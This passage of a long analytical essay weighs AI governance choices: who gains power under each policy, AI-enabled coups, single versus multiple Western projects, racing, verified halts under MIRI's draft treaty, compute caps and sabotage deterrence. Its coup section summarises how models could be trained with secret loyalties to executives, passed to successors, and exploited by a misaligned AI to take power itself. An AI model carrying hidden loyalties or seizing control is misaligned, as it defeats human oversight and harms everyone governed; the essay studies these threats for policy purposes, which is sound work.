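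Narayanan disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about when to act. He accepts AI doing more and more of the research as long as people control the overall process, because he does not think an intelligence explosion is close. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the researchers in 2027, and doubt that companies will have aligned it by then. Both sides might accept a rule against fully automating AI research in principle, but they would still have to agree on how to tell when a company was about to break it. Much of the evidence for that is in the material that Anthropic redacted.

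## Who gains power under each policy

If a company handed its research over to AI, its leaders would need far fewer people to go along with them, and outsiders would struggle to see what they were doing. Some people fear this kind of power more than AI escaping control. This fear can lead people to support almost any policy, because they disagree about who would end up with the power under each one.

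*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can get their way despite resistance. Great wealth is not enough by itself, since a rich company can still lose a lawsuit. Concentration of power, as used here, means that a small group, company or state gains control that others cannot check or reverse. People who fear it usually have one of four holders in mind:

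| Who might gain unchecked power | Policies this fear favours | Policies it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A company, or a faction within one | Licensing, public ownership or a halt | Light-touch policy |
| The national government | Several competing private developers | A single national project |
| A rival state | A national project, or a treaty that also binds the rival | Slowing down alone |
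| The body that enforces a halt | Continued development under ordinary law | A treaty halt with intrusive inspections |

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Anyone who seizes a country needs many soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working, and technicians to keep the networks running. Any of them may refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

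*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI could do the work of the people who help carry out a coup. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and the three authors think they could succeed even in an established democracy. Three things would help them: an AI workforce loyal to one person, exclusive access to the strongest models, and loyalties that developers have secretly built into models other people use.

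A company's executives could begin to gain power once AI agents train and test new models, because the executives would no longer depend on hundreds of engineers who might object, resign or talk to a journalist. They could then keep the best model to themselves, so that nobody outside the company had a comparable system for detecting or resisting the company's actions. They could use the model to break into other organisations' computers, plan a political campaign and make money.

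The company would still have no army, so it would have to gain control of someone else's. It could train a model to secretly serve its leaders and sell that model to the armed forces. If the model later helped to build its successors, it could train them to serve the same leaders. The leaders would wait to seize power until enough drones and command systems depended on these models. A small faction with access to the training process might do the same without the chief executive's knowledge.

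A head of state already commands an army and a civil service, and to seize power would only need to make them unable to refuse orders. The government could replace analysts and administrators with AI systems that obey whoever holds office, then do the same with police and soldiers as drones and robots improve. Leaders could justify each replacement as cheaper or faster, so they would not need to stage an open coup. If a president then ignored a court ruling or cancelled an election, too few people might remain in the chain of command for their refusal to matter.

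Both routes need AI to take over real functions outside the laboratory, so slow diffusion offers some protection. It protects more against a company, which must wait for armed forces to depend on its products, than against a government, which can order its own forces to adopt them. The cyberattack looks closest to being feasible, since the July attack by OpenAI's agents suggests that a large cyberattack no longer needs many willing people.

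Even if alignment is solved, an AI that reliably does what its operators intend will help them stage a coup if they want one. *Extreme power concentration* argues that such AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before, because rulers would no longer need their citizens. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy may therefore worry more about power concentration than about rogue AI. The remedies also differ from ordinary alignment work. Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

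The two dangers can also combine. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, people who use AI to seize power must trust it to act for them and cannot easily have other humans oversee it. If the AI is misaligned, this gives it an opportunity to take power for itself.

On 27 February 2026, Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a national security threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for certain autonomous weapons. People who fear state power can point out that a private company was able to refuse, and that the government punished it. Those more worried about companies can ask why an unelected executive should decide what the armed forces may do, even if they agree with this decision.

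The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, cites the dispute as proof that there is no predictable balance between AI companies and the American state. It notes that the leading companies understand their systems better than regulators do. It also warns that these companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a quarrel over taxes or content rules, a form of power that would not require a coup.

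### One Western project or several

Merging Western AI development into a single project would end the rivalry between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. It would also remove the competitors best able to expose or resist whoever ran the project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar say the overall effect is very unclear. Their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

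They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety. Rivals have a reason to scrutinise one another's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

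Centralising American AI development could widen or narrow the US lead over China. Pooling chips would speed up the American project, and a bigger lead would leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by centralising its own efforts, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made, to hold the Americans back. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less innovative. People who want to win the race will see that as a drawback, while people who want more time for alignment may welcome it.

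A project created to beat China might also be politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. This weakens a common argument for a national project, that it could slow down when necessary because no domestic competitor would overtake it.

Centralising AI development in one project could improve or weaken security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best defences. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner. Some weak points increase with a project's size, for example because it has more employees, so one enormous project could have more of them than several small ones. Forethought concludes that centralising is more likely to keep model weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them.

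The effect on power is easier to predict. A company that competes for customers has to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, which gives the rest of society access to strong AI. A monopoly could keep its best system to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can give a single project far more attention than each of five. And fewer independent experts could notice if someone had planted a secret loyalty in its models.

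To limit these dangers, a government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A competing company has to share its technology to survive, but a monopoly shares only because a policy requires it, and the people running the project might become powerful enough to ignore the policy.

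Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and accept that a much higher chance might outweigh the risk from concentrated power. This is a crux for anyone who shares MIRI's higher estimates, but only if centralising would make AI takeover much less likely. Davidson and Hadshar doubt it would, because they expect China to speed up in response. They would also reconsider their conclusion if the government could not secure several companies, if regulation could not restrain those companies, or if China lacked the chips to speed up.

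Some people support a single project because they think one will emerge anyway and would rather design it early. They argue that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and still cover their costs. If training costs $100 billion and total revenue is $250 billion, two equal competitors would each earn $125 billion and make a profit. If total revenue is $150 billion, the market would support only one, unless governments subsidised a second.

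The leading developer might also use AI self-improvement to get so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. A government could narrow the gap by, for example, requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. That would keep several developers close to the frontier, but it would also give more of them dangerous models and make those models easier to steal.

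The choice between one project and several may matter less than how well each is run. A single project could be an unaccountable monopoly or an institution with working checks, and several companies could face effective or pointless rules. Davidson and Hadshar also describe mixtures of the two. A central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then give private companies models slightly behind its best. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The blocking power that Anthropic asked for in September 2026 is similar to that last arrangement but milder, since it would apply to unsafe models and leave several companies in business.

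### Spending a lead on safety

People who fear a rival state usually want their own country to take the lead and keep it. Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for this in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thought a comfortable lead would help with alignment, because the United States could give up part of it during the intelligence explosion to put more effort into safety. It could then use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

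On this view, racing and caution are compatible, because a country has to race first to be careful later. That may be true if the lead is long enough. In the earlier example of moderately hard alignment, using the entire American lead for research (nine months, at the top of Sacks's estimate) would lower the risk only from 30% to about 25%. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, the same nine months would lower the risk to about 5%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do alignment research.

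Nobody can assume that one country will be substantially ahead of the other, according to a Lawfare interview with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Espionage could also shorten any lead. A country that takes safety seriously moves more slowly than one that does not, so its lead may shrink during the years when it is supposed to grow.

Rendall and colleagues respond directly to Aschenbrenner, whose plan they think rests on three shaky assumptions. The first is that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it. The second is that the United States could then either frighten China into accepting an American safety regime or disarm China without unacceptable harm. The third is that the American government would care about safety. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has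 shown little concern about alignment.

States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons why the pursuit of superintelligence might not lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if they saw that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Awareness of superintelligence therefore makes governments more careful about losing control, but also gives them a reason to strike.

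War could begin even if nobody had planned a preventive attack. A government can count a rival's missiles but cannot easily measure how good its AI is, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might already have lost control of some of its computers without knowing it. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines or make missile defences impenetrable, which would leave a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence that tried this. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of losing the ability to retaliate could still make a state attack first.

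An American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States, which is a problem for anyone who wants to race mainly to prevent tyranny. Suppose a national project would cut the chance of domination by a foreign state from 20% to 10%, but raise the chance that someone seizes power at home from 2% to 12%. The total would stay at 22%, so someone who considers both kinds of tyranny equally bad would gain nothing from racing, and it would add the danger of war or a rushed system. Someone could still favour the project if they think that domestic institutions would eventually recover but a foreign conqueror would never leave.

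Supporters of racing can fairly reply that choosing not to race does not remove the rival, and that a government that controls superintelligence can do great harm whether or not anyone raced against it. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on China not yet racing, which could change. They propose sharing solutions to alignment instead, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI, so even a distrustful government has a reason to share. Sharing would help prevent loss of control, but it would do little to stop a rival from using well-aligned AI to dominate everyone else.

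### Whether a halt needs a surveillance state

A halt would keep companies and states from acquiring superintelligence, but someone would have to enforce it, and opponents fear that the enforcer would become tyrannical. Supporters and opponents met on 18 November 2026 at the DealBook Summit in New York, where Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He had once favoured narrow technical rules, but said that companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

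Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and could use the pause to make them more secure and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, objected that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

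The surveillance a halt requires depends on what it forbids. Today's largest training runs use huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that consume a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could watch those sites without reading anyone's messages, as nuclear inspectors watch enrichment plants without searching homes. A rule against running powerful models, or against research into better algorithms, would require much wider surveillance, because people can do those things with less equipment and in more places.

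Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a halt lasts. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. After ten years it would need only about 100, which could fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors would then have to watch far more people, or the halt would have to restrict research into better algorithms. So a thirty-year halt might need a lot of surveillance even if a two-year pause might need little. This is a problem for people who think alignment is extremely hard, because they need the longest halt.

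Defenders of a halt reply that authoritarianism is a greater risk without one, because AI would keep getting better at monitoring people and at doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Governments can want these tools without a training ban. Domestic surveillance was one of the two uses at issue in the February dispute with Anthropic, when no halt was in force. *Extreme power concentration* makes the more general point that a state whose AI does most of the work can govern without its citizens' consent. On this view, inspecting data centres is a small intrusion that prevents much more intrusive state surveillance and control.

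The reply works best against someone who expects superintelligence soon if nobody stops it. If superintelligence would take fifty years to arrive without a halt, the halt creates an inspection regime now to prevent a distant danger. The reply also assumes that a halt would keep surveillance tools from improving, but the proposal on the DealBook panel would only partly do that. Existing models would stay in use, and some could already help search a population's messages.

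Who gained power would also depend heavily on who controlled inspections. If countries built MIRI's off switch together, several governments would have to agree before anyone could abuse it. This would guard against tyranny, but it could weaken the halt if legitimate use might require the same agreement. Whether inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty without sweeping powers is both a technical and a political question.

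A halt would also affect the balance between companies. Under a common ceiling on training runs, laboratories below the ceiling could catch up with the leaders, whereas a ban on anyone else matching the leaders' existing systems would protect the leaders from competition for as long as it lasted. People who accuse Anthropic of wanting a slowdown to entrench itself should therefore object much more to the ban than to the ceiling.

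### Tyranny, extinction and rival powers

Agreement about who would gain power under each policy would still leave a question of value, which is how bad lasting tyranny is compared with extinction. Set the loss from extinction at 1 and the loss from lasting tyranny at w. A person for whom w is 0.5 would be indifferent between a 10% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of tyranny. If racing would prevent a 30% chance of tyranny under a rival, the extra risk of extinction that this person should accept is 0.3 × w:

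| Loss from tyranny (w) | Most extra extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 45% |

Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and two co-authors that such reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. If several powers did this, each would impose its risk on everyone, including people in countries outside the rivalry, whose own w might be far lower.

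The case for a low w is that people under a tyrant are still alive, and a later generation might be free. Past dictators all died, and their regimes depended on supporters who could change their minds. AI could weaken both limits. A ruler could instruct an AI workforce to preserve the regime after the ruler's death, and each new AI system could be given exactly the same loyalty as the last. If tyranny became permanent, later generations would have no hope of freedom, and w would rise. It could exceed 1 if the regime made most lives not worth living, though an immensely wealthy ruler would have little material reason to make them that bad.

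A tyranny of a hundred years would last for the rest of most living people's lives, but for only a tiny part of a very long human future. How high someone sets w therefore depends partly on whether they count possible future people. Their choice of w also depends on whose values the ruler has. Someone may find it much easier to imagine living under their own country's leaders than under a rival's, but relying on that intuition is dangerous because the person in charge could change without anyone's consent.

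People also disagree about whether many rival powers are safer than one. Forethought argues that concentrated power is unfair to those who lose influence and makes humanity less likely to reflect together and explore different kinds of future. Rivals can also stop one another from seizing control. But each additional developer increases the chance that someone builds an AI that escapes, and rivalry can lead to war or less careful work.

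An invented example shows how the balance depends on values. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of a fatal loss of control. The chance that at least one fails is 5% with one project and about 14% with three. Suppose also that the chance of lasting tyranny is 20% with one project and 8% with three. Adding the two expected losses gives:

| Loss from tyranny (w) | One project | Three projects | Better choice |
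|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.183 | One |
| 0.9 | 0.230 | 0.215 | Three |
| 1.5 | 0.350 | 0.263 | Three |

The two choices are equally good when w, the badness of tyranny relative to extinction, is about 0.77. Given the same probabilities, someone who thinks tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction should prefer three projects, while someone who thinks it is half as bad should prefer one. If racing raised each project's chance of failure to 8%, three projects would be better only if tyranny were more than about 1.4 times as bad as extinction. If all three used the same methods and would fail or succeed together, the extra projects would add no risk, and three would be better for anyone who minds tyranny at all.

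Several projects might also be less dangerous than the example suggests, if well-aligned systems can contain a rogue one. But if attack is much easier than defence, one failure could be enough to kill everyone, so the number of projects matters a great deal. The balance between attack and defence also affects human rivals, because a world of many powers is more stable when none of them can win by striking first.

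Competing powers could also agree, before anyone wins, to share the benefits. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning everything. Both would prefer a guaranteed half if, as seems likely, the first half of such vast wealth matters more to them than the second. The deal would also give them less reason to race. But they can only make it on those terms while neither knows who will win. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has little to gain from sharing, and an earlier promise will restrain it only if others are still strong enough to enforce the deal.

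## Whether a halt can be agreed, enforced and ended

People who say a halt is infeasible may mean that governments would never agree to one, that someone would break it, or that nobody would ever lift it. These are separate cruxes. A campaigner has to consider the chance that governments will sign. A president who already has a signed offer from Beijing needs to consider only whether the deal would hold. Someone who fears a permanent ban should worry more if enforcement is better.

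### Why rivals who would both rather stop keep going

Companies face the same problem as the two countries in the earlier example, because each does better by racing if it expects its rivals to race. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). Seven months later, Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to stop only when its rivals do. We might also expect them from a company that wants a reputation for caution without giving anything up to earn it.

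In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, the blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) defends staying in the race. Decker argues that safety measures take money and time that only a company with a lead can spare. In Decker's view, if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and the industry would take bigger risks.

Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") campaigns, which mainly ask individual companies to stop. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

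Much of the practical dispute is about whether stopping alone makes others more likely to stop. Suppose losing the lead lowers expected value by 0.01 on the earlier scale, where a good outcome is worth 1, and a global pause raises it by 0.10. Stopping alone is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a global pause by more than ten percentage points. It gains little time directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

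Inspections can change a country's incentives even if they are far from perfect. The person in the earlier example who scored a world led by the rival at 0 would be tempted to cheat, because they valued racing alone at 0.50 and mutual restraint at 0.45. Suppose that if inspectors catch the cheating, the rival starts racing too, an outcome this person values at 0.25. Cheating is then worse for them than restraint if the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

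The side that keeps its word will want much better odds than that, because undetected cheating by the rival would leave it with nothing. So the demand for strict verification comes mostly from the fear of being cheated, which even a government with no wish to cheat can have.

Agreement to a halt also depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to one. They expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the danger. Even then, leaders could still distrust each other.

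### The diplomacy of 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Paris Call gives its signatories no assurance about the rivals they most fear. Shared alerts could still help after an incident like July's.

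The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have started talking. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

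Scher and colleagues outline steps toward their treaty that could be used to measure this progress. The two heads of state would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems, and give notice before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after taking these steps.

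The incident channel is part of the second of these steps, but the separate accounts of the Shenzhen talks do not amount to the first. Anyone who thought the two governments would never discuss superintelligence should now be more hopeful about an agreement, but those who expected them to talk without ever accepting limits have seen little reason to change their minds.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would ban

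The United States and China would lead the coalition in MIRI's draft and be the first members of its Executive Council. The draft bans developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the practical limits apply to compute. The draft counts floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs:

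| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned |

The cap is below the compute used to train some models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using such models, but developers could not train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and because algorithms would probably improve before the treaty took effect.

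### Finding the chips and watching the researchers

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move the hardware to a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the cap, so hobbyists could do little with the chips they kept. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in under three hours, so occasional visits would not be enough to enforce it.

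Inspectors would therefore have continuous access to declared sites. They could install cameras and power meters, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but would struggle to train a new model.

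Small clusters would be harder to find than large ones. Satellites can spot a site with 100,000 chips by its power lines and heat, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips would be easier to track because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

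The draft also bans or controls research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview researchers, monitor where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

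This plan assumes that people do the research, but METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Interviews with staff would reveal little about what thousands of AI agents were working on. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that once it could, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more intrusive measures. A treaty signed in December 2026 would probably need controls on use from the start, at least for the strongest internal models.

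Another weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection of a suspected secret site by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this. A refusal would be a warning sign, but the government might only be protecting an ordinary military secret.

Punishment would begin with sanctions, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit this is difficult in practice. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. Scher and colleagues cite many such treaties as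 precedents, but only as evidence that governments can adopt these mechanisms, not that the mechanisms will work.

### How long a compute cap would last

Algorithms improve, so a fixed cap permits more capable systems every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If a system needs N times as much compute as the cap allows, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the cap stops blocking it after ln N ÷ ln g years:

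| Yearly fall in the compute needed | System needs 10 times the cap | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 12.6 years | 25.3 years | 37.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 27-fold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

The top row is an invented case in which the research ban works well but not perfectly. The bottom two rows account for the acceleration since the 2024 estimate. By Cotra's reasoning, algorithms at Anthropic may be improving two to three times as fast as before. Doubling the pace raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9 (3 squared), and tripling it raises the factor to 27 (3 cubed). These two rows are only illustrations because they apply one company's acceleration to an older estimate for the whole field.

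The draft lets officials lower the cap as algorithms improve. At the threefold rate, they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year to keep blocking the same systems. The number of chips people could own without inspection would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Officials would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

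A system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need only 10^22 after a little over four years. If officials left the limits unchanged, someone with 16 chips could then train it in about a week without asking anyone's permission.

How long a halt can last therefore depends mostly on whether governments can slow research. Carlsmith thinks algorithmic progress is much harder to restrain than access to compute, because research is harder to monitor and prevent. He adds that chips outside the agreement become more powerful as algorithms improve. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

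Someone who thinks a research ban would fail can still expect a cap to hold for a few years. That might be enough for someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard and wants a two-year pause, but it would not be enough for someone who wants a thirty-year halt.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries might also hold one another back without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, in the extreme, bomb it. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", compares it with nuclear deterrence and argues that it already describes the position of the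 leading AI powers.

The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and sabotage it before it succeeds.

Large data centres are easy to detect, but it is hard to find out what happens inside them. Satellite images cannot show whether a site is serving customers or training a superintelligence, and a breakthrough in algorithms produces no extra heat to detect. Spies can help, so better security at laboratories could make deterrence less stable by keeping them out. This conflicts with Christiano's aim of using a pause to improve laboratories' security.

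Past sabotage has tended to delay programmes without ending them. In 2010 the Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The programme continued, and in June 2025 the same two countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A government that expected sabotage could bury its data centres or spread its chips among many sites. Sabotage works much better before a model exists than afterwards, because developers can keep copies of a finished model in several places.

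The third condition concerns breakout time, the time between a state starting its bid and reaching a position where sabotage can no longer stop it. Suppose rivals need two months to notice the bid, three to decide what to do and one to act. They would have plenty of time to respond to an 18-month breakout, but a four-month one would be over before they had decided. Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has little reason to trust deterrence. A treaty could lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft treaty nevertheless keeps the chips, because existing AI is useful.

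Deterrence also requires a shared understanding of what would provoke an attack. Companies train larger models all the time, and a government could mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance. This is one reason a world that relies on threats of sabotage could have a high risk of war, as Barnett and Scher judged. The draft treaty relies on the same threat as a last resort, but its thresholds would make it clearer to everyone what could trigger an attack.

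### Whether a halt would ever end

Katja Grace (2026), a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. She thinks they also assume that future people will be much less able than we are to act on what they want. She acknowledges that she may be missing something.

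Three weeks later, wolajacy (2026) took the opposite view in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*. The post argues that AI advances through only two basic forces: Moore's law, the slow long-run improvement in chips, and investment, which works quickly but depends on momentum and market sentiment. On this view, a pause would probably frighten investors away, and restarting would then be difficult.

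Grace's argument is about whether people would want to restart, and wolajacy's is about whether they could afford to. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times, which gives Grace some support. A restart would also become cheaper if Moore's law continued. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $39 million in twenty years. On those numbers, lost investment would cause a long delay but not a permanent stop, though that distinction may be little comfort to someone who expects to die during the delay.

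Neither argument addresses who would have the authority to lift a halt. The halt in MIRI's draft has no expiry date. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, established agreement on how to align a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. A country that was ahead in other technologies or feared losing its position might have a reason to do so even after the danger had passed. A pause with an end date would instead expire if either country refused to renew it.

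Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping all progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe. He says an international body would find green-lighting hard without sharing algorithms and other secrets among the countries involved. He also warns that governments may not be able to postpone this problem, because if the halt is not fully enforced, they could soon have to decide what to allow.

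A pause that removes more danger can be worthwhile despite a higher chance of becoming permanent. In the earlier pause example, the expected benefit was 0.05 and the costs, leaving aside the chance of never restarting, were 0.03. If a world without superintelligence is worth half as much as one that builds it safely, that pause stops being worthwhile once the chance that it never ends exceeds 4%. If the pause reduced the risk by 0.30 instead of 0.10, with the same other costs, the limit would be 24%. People who accept Grace's claim that the chance is low may therefore still disagree about whether it is low enough to justify a pause.

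### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours a short pause just before deployment in many of the cases he models, but he also lists 14 ways that a pause or a campaign for one could do harm. He does not say which kinds of pause each applies to. Ten of them concern the pause itself:

| Possible harm | If one company or country pauses | Under a treaty |
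|---|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people are less willing to pause later | Yes | Yes |
| Poor rules add bureaucracy without reducing the real risks | Yes, if a government writes them | Yes |
| Development continues in secret or moves to less careful developers | Yes, and rivals need not even hide | Yes, through secret projects and countries that do not join |
| An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military | Yes, for a national pause | Yes, if military sites are exempt |
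| Members cheat, or accusations of cheating cause a conflict | No | Yes |
| A recession makes people more pessimistic and hostile | Mainly in the country that pauses | Yes |
| The world waits longer for AI that could reduce other dangers | Only slightly, if rivals are close behind | Yes |
| Enforcement leads towards totalitarian rule | Unlikely | Yes |
| Chips and algorithms accumulate, then cause a sudden jump | Only slightly, because rivals keep using them | Yes, unless the treaty limits both |
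| A temporary stop becomes permanent | Only for whoever stopped | Yes |

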